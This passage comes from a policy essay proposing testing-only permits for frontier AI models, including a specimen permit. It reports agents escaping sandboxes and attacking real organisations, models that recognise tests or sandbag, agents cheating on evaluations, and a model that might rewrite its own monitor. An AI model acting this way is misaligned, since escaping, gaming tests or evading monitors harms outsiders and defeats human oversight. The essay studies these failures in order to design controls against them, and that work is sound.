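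METR acknowledged these limits when it tested GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, it said that its tests were not enough to rule out all large-scale risks from the model, partly because testing before release does not address internal deployment. It based its tentative conclusion about the model mainly on a general understanding of what AI systems could do at the time. An authority that received such a report would rely on the evaluator's judgement as much as on the scores.

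Models may also recognise that they are being tested. For the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guesswork. Recognising a test does not by itself change the result, but the result is hard to interpret if the model acts differently when it thinks the situation is real. In this year's incidents, for example, Anthropic's research model stopped attacking a company once it concluded that the company was real.

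The more worrying possibility is that a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart explain that retraining the model on examples of right answers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability. This works for known software flaws, but not for a kind of attack that no human has thought of, because testers have no examples of it.

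In the earlier worked example, the test failed 200 of 250 unsafe models, and the average value per model was +42.5. If a quarter of those 200 recognised the test and behaved well, the test would fail only 150 and the average value would drop to +22.5. If the test caught fewer than about 38% of unsafe models, the authority would do better to refuse every model untested.

Tests provide stronger evidence about misuse than about a model's autonomous behavior. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers have to find at least the abilities that the criminals would find, which is possible if the testers have better access and more skill. To judge what a model might do on its own, they have to find every ability it could draw on, including those that no person has managed to bring out. An authority could reasonably approve a release based on good misuse tests, but it would need more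 than test scores to be confident about a highly autonomous model.

### When a model needs a new test

Evidence about an AI system can go out of date within weeks, whereas a geologist's measurements of a deposit stay useful for years. METR points out that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, so the report did not cover the most capable model its staff were using.

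Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful, because developers adjust their models constantly. A sensible rule would depend on what had changed:

- **The weights.** The developer repeats a fixed set of tests, and the model needs a full evaluation if the scores rise by more than chance could explain. On a set of 200 tasks, a rise from 40 solved to 44 could easily be luck, but a rise to 60 probably isn't.
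- **The tools or the running time.** An agent with new software, internet access or more hours to work needs new tests even if the weights are the same, because these changes can greatly increase what it achieves.
- **The safeguards.** The developer tests the new safeguards. Earlier results about what the model can do without safeguards remain valid.
- **Outside knowledge.** If researchers find a better way to bring out a model's abilities, old results may be too low even though nobody has touched the model.

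Each updated model should be compared with the last version that had a full evaluation. Suppose a rise of five percentage points requires a full evaluation, and a developer makes ten updates that each add two points. If each version is compared only with the one before, the model gains 20 points without triggering a full evaluation. Regulators make the same mistake when they approve ten oil wells one at a time because each removes only 3% of a habitat.

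The depth of the test can vary too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that a significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for the largest jumps and for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. Under a release-approval regime, that decision would always depend on the results, so the first evaluation of each new model would call for white-box access.

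### What is easier with AI

When investigators tried to work out how LL601 rice had escaped from its trials, some of the evidence no longer existed, but an AI developer can keep a transcript of everything an agent does. Anthropic found its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they could carry them out. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this means it blocked at least 21,000.

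A second system checked completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. No crop inspector could watch that much activity. But only about 50 of those transcripts reached a person, and the figures do not show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

AI tests are also much easier to repeat than crop trials. Forty crop results without any spread were consistent with a risk as high as 7% per field. A tester can run the same version of a model 3,000 times. If nothing goes wrong, the same calculation puts the risk below about 0.1% per run. That limit applies only to the conditions of the test, and it may still be too high for a model in heavy use. If 30,000 agents each finished one task a day, a risk of 0.1% would mean 30 failures a day.

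The tester can also change one detail and rerun the exercise from the same starting point, as Anthropic did with the Opus 4.7 incident, whereas an agronomist cannot repeat last summer's field trial under the same conditions with a different fence.

AI tests are also easier to stop. The UK AI Security Institute ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm in July, whereas nobody can recover pollen that a plant has already spread. A shutdown cannot undo what an agent has already done, so it helps most when someone monitors the agent from the start.

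An authority benefits from all this only if it can see the records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. An inspector with that access could read the transcripts while a test was running and see whether the company had started using the model for ordinary work.

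## What would a testing-only permit contain?

A testing-only permit must let people do something dangerous on purpose without giving the developer anything to sell. American law already does this for other products. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* allows a company to ship an unapproved drug for clinical trials but not to sell it commercially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues experimental permits for reusable suborbital rockets under Part 437 of its regulations. California has separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins (legally called "select agents") must register with the federal government.

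A permit for a frontier model can borrow from all four. It also needs controls that none of them has, because a model, unlike a drug or a rocket, can search for ways out of a test. Developers and governments have worked out many of those controls since the incidents of July 2026.

### The argument for running the test

An application would start with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Writers on AI disagree about which activities need one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and AISI includes training in its definition.

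An applicant for a testing permit would argue that specific people can run specific tests at a specific site without unacceptable risk to outsiders, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The strongest version of this argument assumes that the model is very dangerous, so winning it does not help the developer show that the model is safe to release.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The reviewers are OpenAI's own safety group and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, whereas a permit would have someone outside the company review the safety case.

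That person should look most closely at how the safeguards depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has three layers of protection and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 tests. If there is also a 2% chance of a fault that disables all three, such as the failure of a server that every layer, including the sandbox and the monitor, relies on, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high. An applicant who multiplies the three failure rates without checking for shared faults has given only weak evidence that the test is safe.

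### Naming the model, the people and the place

One model name can cover many versions, so the permit should identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. An inspector can recalculate it on the test server and see whether it matches the permit. The hash does not cover the model's safeguards, tools or instructions, so the permit has to list those separately.

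A testing permit would be of little use if every small change invalidated it. Federal law requires each experimental rocket permit to specify which kinds of modification the operator can make without invalidating it. A permit for testing an AI model could, for example, allow the developer to fix a faulty test exercise but not to train the model further or give it new tools.

The select agent rules are a good precedent for naming people and places in a permit. A laboratory registers to hold particular agents at a particular location, and its staff cannot access those agents until they pass a federal security check. A testing authority could approve a list of testers and compare the access logs with it.

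The permit must also bind the contractor that runs the test environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Drug companies often hire contract research organisations, which can take on some of their legal obligations as well as their work. A contractor could take on duties under an AI permit in the same way.

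### Purpose and hazard class

The purpose clause states the question the test is meant to answer. Without it, any use of the model could count as testing, since people always learn something about a tool by using it.

The drug rules tie the scale of a trial to its purpose. A first trial in people generally involves 20 to 80 subjects, and the last trials before a marketing application usually involve several hundred to several thousand. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the safety of every phase, but it concentrates on scientific quality only from the second phase. An authority for AI tests should check scientific quality from the start, because a badly designed hacking exercise exposes outsiders to risk and may produce nothing that helps decide on release.

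The hazard class determines how strict the other clauses are. Question-and-answer tests could be exempt, just as drugs meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals are exempt from the main drug-trial rules. The strictest class would cover long hacking runs like those that went wrong in 2026.

Classes based on older models can become dangerously lenient. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both with their cyber safeguards off, broke in on every completed run. A site that could safely hold the older model might not safely hold either of the newer ones. The authority should therefore reassess the class whenever a model does something no earlier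 model could do.

Inspectors can compare a random sample of transcripts with the application to catch a tester who has described a dangerous exercise as a mild one.

### Limits on time, copies and runs

An experimental rocket permit lasts a year, and the operator can apply to renew it. A year is too long for a frontier model, since the developer could use the model in-house for most of its commercial life and describe that as testing. A few weeks is more sensible, with an extension if the testers find something surprising. A duty from the drug rules would also be useful. Once a company seems to have enough data to apply for marketing approval, it must not unduly prolong the trial.

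A limit on the number of runs stops a test from growing into ordinary use, but too few runs give false reassurance. At the usual 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, while 30 rule out only rates above about 10%. AISI found that raising the computing power allowed for each run changed both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. The authority should work out the limits on runs and computing power from the question in the purpose clause.

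Each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. If each copy had a 1% chance of being stolen during a test, two copies would carry a risk of about 2%, and ten copies almost 10%. Select agent laboratories keep inventories for the same reason. An inventory check can reveal a missing vial but not a copied file, so inspectors of AI systems have to look for the copying itself. They can detect it from logs of every access to the weights, as long as the people who could copy the files cannot edit the logs.

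### Network access

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people in July. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, explains what AISI changed before resuming. With support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessed how it designs the exercises and their environments. AISI can now resume most of its evaluation activity, and describes this as the first phase of ongoing work.

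American agencies have published similar advice. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them, operators should let agents reach only the network addresses on a strict list and should route that traffic through a monitored gateway. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.)

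A permit could make this a binding rule and, in the strictest class, ban internet access entirely. OpenAI now considers training its frontier models without internet access the responsible approach. Compliance with even a total ban would need to be checked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error.

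Inspectors can see from the gateway's records what got out by the expected route. For other routes, the agencies recommend canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. If an agent uses the password, it has gone somewhere it should not have.

Anthropic already asks its testers to run escape trials first, and OpenAI runs them continuously with teams of its strongest models. But if the barrier fails, the trial causes the accident it was meant to prevent. The agencies advise using AI systems for such trials only where actions outside the exercise could not harm critical systems. The permit should therefore cover escape trials and require them to have their own barriers and supervision, rather than treat them as setup to be done the week before.

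Barriers should also limit what an agent can learn. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with that information could more easily recognise a test, and impersonate someone if it gets out.

### Security of the weights

The American practices give special attention to channels that an agent could use to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. The permit's other clauses would not be able to constrain an agent that did either. People could also steal the weights. After its own incidents, Anthropic began reducing the number of staff and automated accounts that can access its weights, according to ITPro.

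A cap on outgoing data is easy to specify and measure. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the test site can send out only five gigabytes a day. Stealing all the weights over the network would take 400 days. During a 30-day permit, at most 150 gigabytes could leave, less than a tenth of the total. The cap would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, or from copying a few thousand useful answers to train another model. The permit would therefore also need to require guards at the door and limit who can question the model.

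### Live monitoring and stop conditions

OpenAI's current rules provide a benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

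In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, but its designers already knew what had happened. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Even so, an hour between a concern and a pause is too long for the most dangerous tests. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 real systems in about that time. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. The strictest class of permit should require this kind of blocking.

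When the monitor stops a run, testers can't tell whether the agent would have succeeded. If the monitor ends 30 of 300 runs and the agent completes its task in 60 of the other 270, its success rate without blocking could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. The testers should report the stopped runs separately and not count them as failures. They should also read the transcripts of successful runs to check for cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

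The stop conditions should include a failure of the monitor. The authority can test this clause by staging a violation without warning and timing how long the site takes to halt. Under the American practices, the organisation's senior leaders decide whether to restart. OpenAI's rebuilt server in July is a strong reason for a permit to require outside consent instead.

### Incident reports

The October practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. They define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. Organisations can voluntarily report both to CAISI and the NSA.

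The definition of a control incident is too narrow for a permit. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the definition treats an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. This makes sense for studying how agents misbehave, but an agent that wipes a company's database does the same harm whether or not an attacker told it to. The permit holder should report any effect outside the test, whatever caused it.

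Near-misses may go unreported because the person who decides whether an event counts is often the person who missed its importance, as could have happened with OpenAI's server outage. A safer permit would list events that the holder must always report, such as an outage of any server that helps contain the test or any use of a decoy password.

Someone may also find a fault months later, during another customer's test. The SC Media column suggests that testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network rules and the safeguards in force. A tester that discovered a bad configuration could then tell every affected customer which runs had used it. Keeping these records would take little effort, and reconstructing them afterwards is slow and sometimes impossible.

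California's regulation of driverless cars shows how an authority can respond to a bad report. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. The department left in place Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver. Because the permits were separate, it could take the driverless cars out of service without stopping all research into what had gone wrong.

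### Insurance and a bond

Insurance pays the victims, while the permit holder forfeits a bond if it breaks the rules. California's Vehicle Code requires a company to show $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance before it tests autonomous cars. Rocket operators must cover the largest loss that the FAA considers reasonably probable. The government may help to pay larger claims against holders of a full launch licence, but not against holders of experimental permits.

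The FAA's method suits AI better than a fixed sum, because the possible damage varies widely between tests. But it would be harder to apply to AI, because malicious code can spread anywhere, while a rocket's debris can land only within a certain distance. Insurers also have very few incidents from which to estimate a premium. The first policies would probably be expensive and full of exclusions, and a university could not afford one. The developer could insure outside testers under its own policy. The insurer should have to warn the authority before cancelling, so that a test does not continue without cover.

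The size of the bond depends on how much a developer could gain by cheating and how likely inspectors are to catch it. Suppose that secretly using a model for other work during a test is worth $30 million, and that inspectors catch one case in four. The penalty must then exceed $120 million for cheating to lose money on average. If inspectors caught three cases in four, the penalty would only need to exceed $40 million.

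### When the test ends

Under the drug rules, a company must arrange the return or disposal of unused supplies when an investigator's part in a trial ends. The equivalent for a model would be deleting the testers' copies. However, the October practices call for preserving the weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them. Missing evidence hampered the LL601 rice investigation.

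A permit can satisfy both needs by requiring the tester to delete its working copies and the developer to keep one sealed copy that nobody can run without the authority's consent. The transcripts should be stored for at least a year or two, since Anthropic found its January incident only in August. An inspector can account for the copies made under the permit and check the access logs for others, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

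The tester then sends the authority a final report, as holders of pesticide permits do. The report should cover failed and abandoned runs as well as successful ones. Otherwise a developer could report only the runs that made its model look safe.

### No revenue and no other work

A tester who earns money from a test has a reason to make it larger and longer than the science requires. The drug rules let a company charge trial participants only with the FDA's written permission, and only if the drug is so expensive that the company could not run the trial without charging. The company can recover direct costs, such as making and shipping the doses, but not research and development, and an independent accountant must approve the figures.

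The equivalent rule for medical devices is looser. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices* shows that a company can also charge enough to recover research and development costs. This rule would work poorly for AI because training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer could charge commercial prices for years and still be recovering its costs. The drug rule would prevent this by limiting charges to the cost of the computing power and staff time used in the test itself.

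Both sets of rules also forbid promotion. A drug company can publish its findings but cannot claim in its advertising that an unapproved drug is safe or effective. A developer under a testing permit should be free to publish scores, including impressive ones, but not to advertise the model as government-tested, because customers could easily read that as approval.

Non-testing work inside the company, such as using the model for the developer's own research, is harder to police than revenue because it produces no invoices. To detect it, the authority can compare the computing time the model used with the time needed for the runs in the test plan. If the plan accounts for 600 hours and the machines ran for 1,000, the developer has to explain the other 400.

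### No claim to release

Under the last clause, the permit gives its holder no right to release approval, no priority in getting it and no grounds to expect it. The clause should also rule out compensation for a product that is refused release, given what explorers have claimed from governments after being refused. Officials can undermine the clause by making friendly promises, so it should state that no official's assurance can change it. The authority is the party most likely to breach this clause, and a published record of its meetings with developers would help outsiders notice if it did.

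The clause should not limit the developer's right to a fair hearing, and it cannot override a statute that entitles a developer whose tests succeed to approval.

### A specimen permit

The following permit is for an imaginary model. All its names and numbers are invented.

*Testing permit 14: Heron-3*

1. *Model.* This permit covers the version of Heron-3 whose fingerprint appears in Annex A. Larkfield AI, the developer, may switch off its cyber safeguards for the tests. Any further training or new tool requires a new permit.
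2. *Holders and site.* Larkfield and Northgate Testing hold this permit jointly, and each is liable for breaches by either. Only the 15 people in Annex B may use the model, and only in Northgate's Hall 2.
3. *Purpose and class.* The holders may test whether Heron-3 can break into a simulated company network without human help. The hazard class is 3, the highest.
4. *Limits.* The permit runs from 1 to 30 March 2027. It allows 300 runs of up to 24 hours each and two copies of the weights. Larkfield may not run any other copy of this version during that time.
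5. *Network.* Hall 2 has no internet connection. One line carries logs to the Authority and nothing back, with a limit of five gigabytes a day. An inspector checks the site before the first run and after every change to the network.
6. *Weights.* The copies stay encrypted on the servers in Annex C. Two listed people must approve each access.
7. *Monitoring.* A monitor blocks any action against a target outside Annex D before it takes effect. A trained person is on duty during every run. The holders stop all runs if an agent gets past the monitor, the monitor fails or an agent uses a decoy. They may restart only with the Authority's written consent.
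8. *Reports.* The holders report any effect outside Hall 2 within one hour. They report near-misses, and any outage of a server in Annex C, within 24 hours.
9. *Money.* Larkfield maintains $500 million of insurance that covers both holders. It also posts a bond of $150 million, which it forfeits if it deliberately breaches clause 4, 8 or 10.
10. *Other use.* Nobody may pay for access beyond the direct cost of the tests. The holders may not use the model's output for other work or to train any model.
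11. *End of the test.* Within seven days, Northgate deletes its copy and Larkfield seals the other. The holders keep all transcripts for two years and send the Authority a full report within 30 days.
12. *No claim.* This permit creates no right to release or internal deployment, no priority, and no claim to compensation if the Authority refuses either. No official may promise otherwise.

### Three hard cases

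Suppose that, three weeks into the test, Larkfield's engineers ask Heron-3 to fix a fault in the company's billing software. Clause 3 does not cover the request, and clause 10 forbids them to use the repair. They would also have to carry the code out of Hall 2 by hand, because the hall has no connection to the company's systems. An inspector who compared each run with the test plan would find that this one was not in the plan.

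The specimen is less clear about whether the engineers may ask the model to fix the software that runs the test. That work serves the purpose of the permit, and the code never leaves the building, but the model could then be rewriting the program that monitors or scores it. Clause 7 needs another sentence barring the model from changing any software that contains, monitors or scores it.

The engineers could also wait until the permit ends in April. Clause 4 would then no longer stop Larkfield from running other copies, and clause 12 gives it no right to deploy the model internally. But if no law requires such a right, Larkfield can break the seal and breach only clause 11. It can avoid even that breach by training the model slightly further and using the new version. Only a general rule on internal use would prevent this.

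In the second case, a bank that hopes to buy Heron-3 asks to join as a tester. It offers four security specialists and pays Larkfield $3 million for "consulting". The payment breaches clause 10 if it exceeds the bank's share of the direct costs, and the specialists cannot enter without the Authority's approval. Inspectors would need to read the contract, since the bank could instead pay Larkfield through a larger order after release.

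The bank might still be a useful tester because it knows how a real bank's network differs from an invented one. Drug trials also routinely enrol patients who may later buy the drug. The Authority could accept the bank's specialists if the bank paid nothing, tested a replica with fake customer data, and received neither a discount nor priority access. The specialists should also have a written test plan. A company that wants to "see what the model can do for us" is sampling a product, which would count as test marketing under the drug rules.

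This case exposes a mistake in clause 10. Suppose Heron-3 breaks into the replica through a flaw that also exists in the bank's real systems. Repairing those systems would use the model's output for other work, so the specimen would forbid the repair and leave the bank's customers at risk. If the flaw were in widely used software, the ban would endanger many other companies too. The clause should require the holders to report such flaws to whoever can fix them, through a channel the Authority can see. Larkfield could not charge for the information.

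The third case concerns Heron-4. Larkfield has thousands of hours of transcripts showing an agent attacking a network, which would make excellent training data. Clause 10 bars training on them because they could make the next model a better attacker and could also spoil the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that a good test has to be one they have never seen. A model trained on the answers could look more capable than it was. If the transcripts included examples of agents that were caught misbehaving, the model might also learn what the testers look for.

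A complete ban goes too far, though. Monitors are themselves AI models, and transcripts of real escape attempts are probably the best material for training them. Developers could also use the transcripts to train later models not to attack strangers. The Authority could allow developers to train monitors on the transcripts in general, and allow safety training for other models case by case, provided it replaces the exercises involved before the next evaluation.

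Larkfield might train on the transcripts without asking. To detect this, testers can hide random strings of characters in their files. A later model that can complete one of those strings was almost certainly trained on the file. If it can't, that proves little, because a careful developer could have removed the strings first. Comparing scores on old and new exercises is harder to evade. If Heron-4 solved 80 of 100 old exercises but only 50 of 100 new ones that experts considered equally difficult, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

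By then the first permit, which named only Heron-3, would have expired, so the restriction on the transcripts has to outlast the permit and apply to anyone who receives them. An application to test Heron-4 should also state whether the model was trained on material from any earlier test, so that the Authority knows before it chooses the exercises.

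## Should there be two permits, one or none, and who should decide?

A permit like Heron-3's makes sense only if a government licenses dangerous tests and decides on release separately. Most people who have proposed licensing frontier AI would divide the process elsewhere, and some people would require no permit at any stage.

### A licence to build and a licence to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of the two-licence idea. A company would need a government licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Much as with drug approval, the company would get and keep the release licence by showing that it met set safety standards. The paper's 24 contributors, who did not necessarily agree with all of it, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

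They gave several reasons for licensing development too. Someone could steal a model before its release. Developers use models internally and let paid testers try them well before deciding whether to release them. A company might also never release a model and instead sell what the model invents. Three years later, a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

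In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divided the process further. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith also described a simpler version with a single release licence whose conditions would cover how the company had trained the model. That would save paperwork, but if the authority discovered poor security only then, it might be months too late to prevent a theft.

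Both proposals treat testing as part of development or as a condition of release, and neither includes a permit for testing alone. A development licence, unlike a testing-only permit, would have covered OpenAI's training run in May, when agents first escaped. But the authority would have to grant a development licence before there was a model to examine.

Anderljung and colleagues themselves raised some of the best objections. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and that it should wait for evidence of large-scale risks that other rules could not handle. They worried that the rules would go out of date, burden safety research or protect established companies, and that officials would know less than the companies they licensed. The incidents of 2026 provide some of that evidence, but officials still lack expertise. CAISI has a small budget and still has no permanent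 leader.

Miles Brundage, one of the paper's contributors, now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the institute's founding framework defines four levels of assurance. An authority could combine audits with licensing by requiring a certain level of assurance before release. Other groups want more than voluntary oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) urged the administration to move to "structured pre-deployment assurance". Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls audits and licensing an emerging consensus, which overstates the agreement.

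### One process with several gates

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a single process, modelled on how the FAA certifies new aircraft designs. A developer planning a very large training run would first apply for authorisation, submitting a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would develop, and proof of its security. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. If the regulator accepted the results, it would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy the model and what safeguards it had to maintain.

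Under this process the regulator knows the model's whole history, and the developer learns early what evidence it will need. Seabed explorers, by contrast, still don't know what a mining application will require, and many have cut their spending.

The drawback is that a regulator who has followed a model for a year and helped plan its tests may find it hard to refuse approval at the end. Justice Douglas's worry about momentum applies to the time officials have spent as well as to the company's money. *Certified Safe* also lists unsanctioned deployment, such as within the company, among its main challenges.

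This regime still has separate permissions if the regulator can refuse at each gate. Requiring separate applications would add little. Having a different official decide at the last gate, one who did not design the tests, would help more.

### Where drugs are a poor guide

Both ideas borrow from drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug approval is strong because it combines required tests with a veto. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. It also has reason to behave well, because most of its future profit depends on new drugs that the same regulator has yet to approve. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so this incentive could be strong for them too.

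Other conditions are harder to meet. A molecule stays the same after approval, but customers can retrain a model or give it new tools, so it is unclear when a modified model needs a new approval. Drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs, but AI testers may not think of the harm that matters. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that banks ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A failed drug can also sit safely on a shelf, while thieves could steal a failed model and use it, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should need approval as well.

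They insist that none of this is an "impossibility result". Few companies develop frontier AI, and the owners of large data centres can notice a large training run, so a regulator could probably find the companies it needed to supervise. Testing methods may also improve.

A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further. An authority should therefore get the evidence it needs before release, while the developer is still seeking its permission, rather than rely on a promise of later tests.

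### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, which would avoid much of the trouble over what counts as a new model. Its illustrative rule covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Some critics argue that laws based on a model's features age badly. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. The critics think a law triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. They add that some risks have little to do with any particular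 model. For example, a company might guard a valuable training method badly or unknowingly hire a saboteur.

Their main comparison is with banking. A bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Similarly, a developer could report regularly on the dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, including those it used internally.

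Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. If a developer split itself into small companies to stay below the limit, courts could treat them as one, as they already do in other fields. The law would also miss dangerous abilities if they spread to small developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

A more immediate gap is that the law would miss contractors. Irregular, which built the environments behind Anthropic's incidents, would be covered only if it spent $1 billion a year on developing AI itself. The law could hold developers responsible for their contractors, but someone would still have to inspect the test sites. Even good supervision of a company does not settle whether it may release a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach allows for that decision, because they take no position on whether the rules should stop at disclosure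 or be as strict as those for nuclear plants. Their approach is best seen as a way to choose who needs permission, and it could work with one permit or two.

Ball later worked on AI policy at the White House and, after leaving, proposed something much lighter for the short term. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the president had no clear legal power to make companies submit models for vetting. They suggested that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks to test a model before release, so that the government could help others prepare their defences. They thought companies would agree, to avoid blame for an attack and to head off a mandatory system. The June export controls on Anthropic showed that the government could exert a lot of pressure without a vetting law.

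### No prior approval

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any approval requirement. He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks measurable, while a language model can behave in ways even its developer cannot predict, so an official certificate would give false comfort. OpenAI could also afford the certificate more easily than a start-up, which could not afford it at all, and this may help explain why economists were not surprised when Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023.

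Lyons would rely on companies' own incentives, backed by lawsuits. Anthropic found the dangers of Mythos in its own tests and held the model back without a government order. Lawsuits would show, case by case, which abilities and design choices cause harm, and the industry could develop its standards from that experience.

He is right about false comfort, but an authority can refuse to let a model that does badly be released without certifying any other model as safe. He also wrote two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's incidents are also a problem for his argument, because neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and people cannot sue over a harm they don't know about.

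Lawsuits can still bring out information. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The public had previously heard of far fewer incidents, although a court has yet to test the claim.

Liability deters risk-taking least when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk. Liability therefore suits ordinary harms, and the case for prior approval depends on very large ones.

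### Testers and deciders

Smith considered several options for an American licensing authority. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls and was building up AI testing. The Energy Department had national laboratories, large computers and a long history of protecting nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Whichever agency did the licensing, Smith thought its most important quality might be speed.

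A single agency for both testing and release would need fewer of the scarce experts and could use what it learned from each test when deciding on release. Two agencies would make it easier to refuse a release, since the one deciding would have no stake in the tests. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and split its work between two agencies, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A Commerce Department that wants American AI companies to win foreign customers has a similar conflict.

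It matters more to separate the people who measure a model's abilities from those who decide whether it can be released. Developers have more reason to hide things from a tester who can block their product. A tester who must also defend a decision may be tempted to report a doubtful result as a clear one. The decision also involves judging how much risk the public should accept, which technical skill does not settle. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports such a division, in which independent organisations test the products and CAISI sets the acceptable level of risk with other agencies and outside experts.

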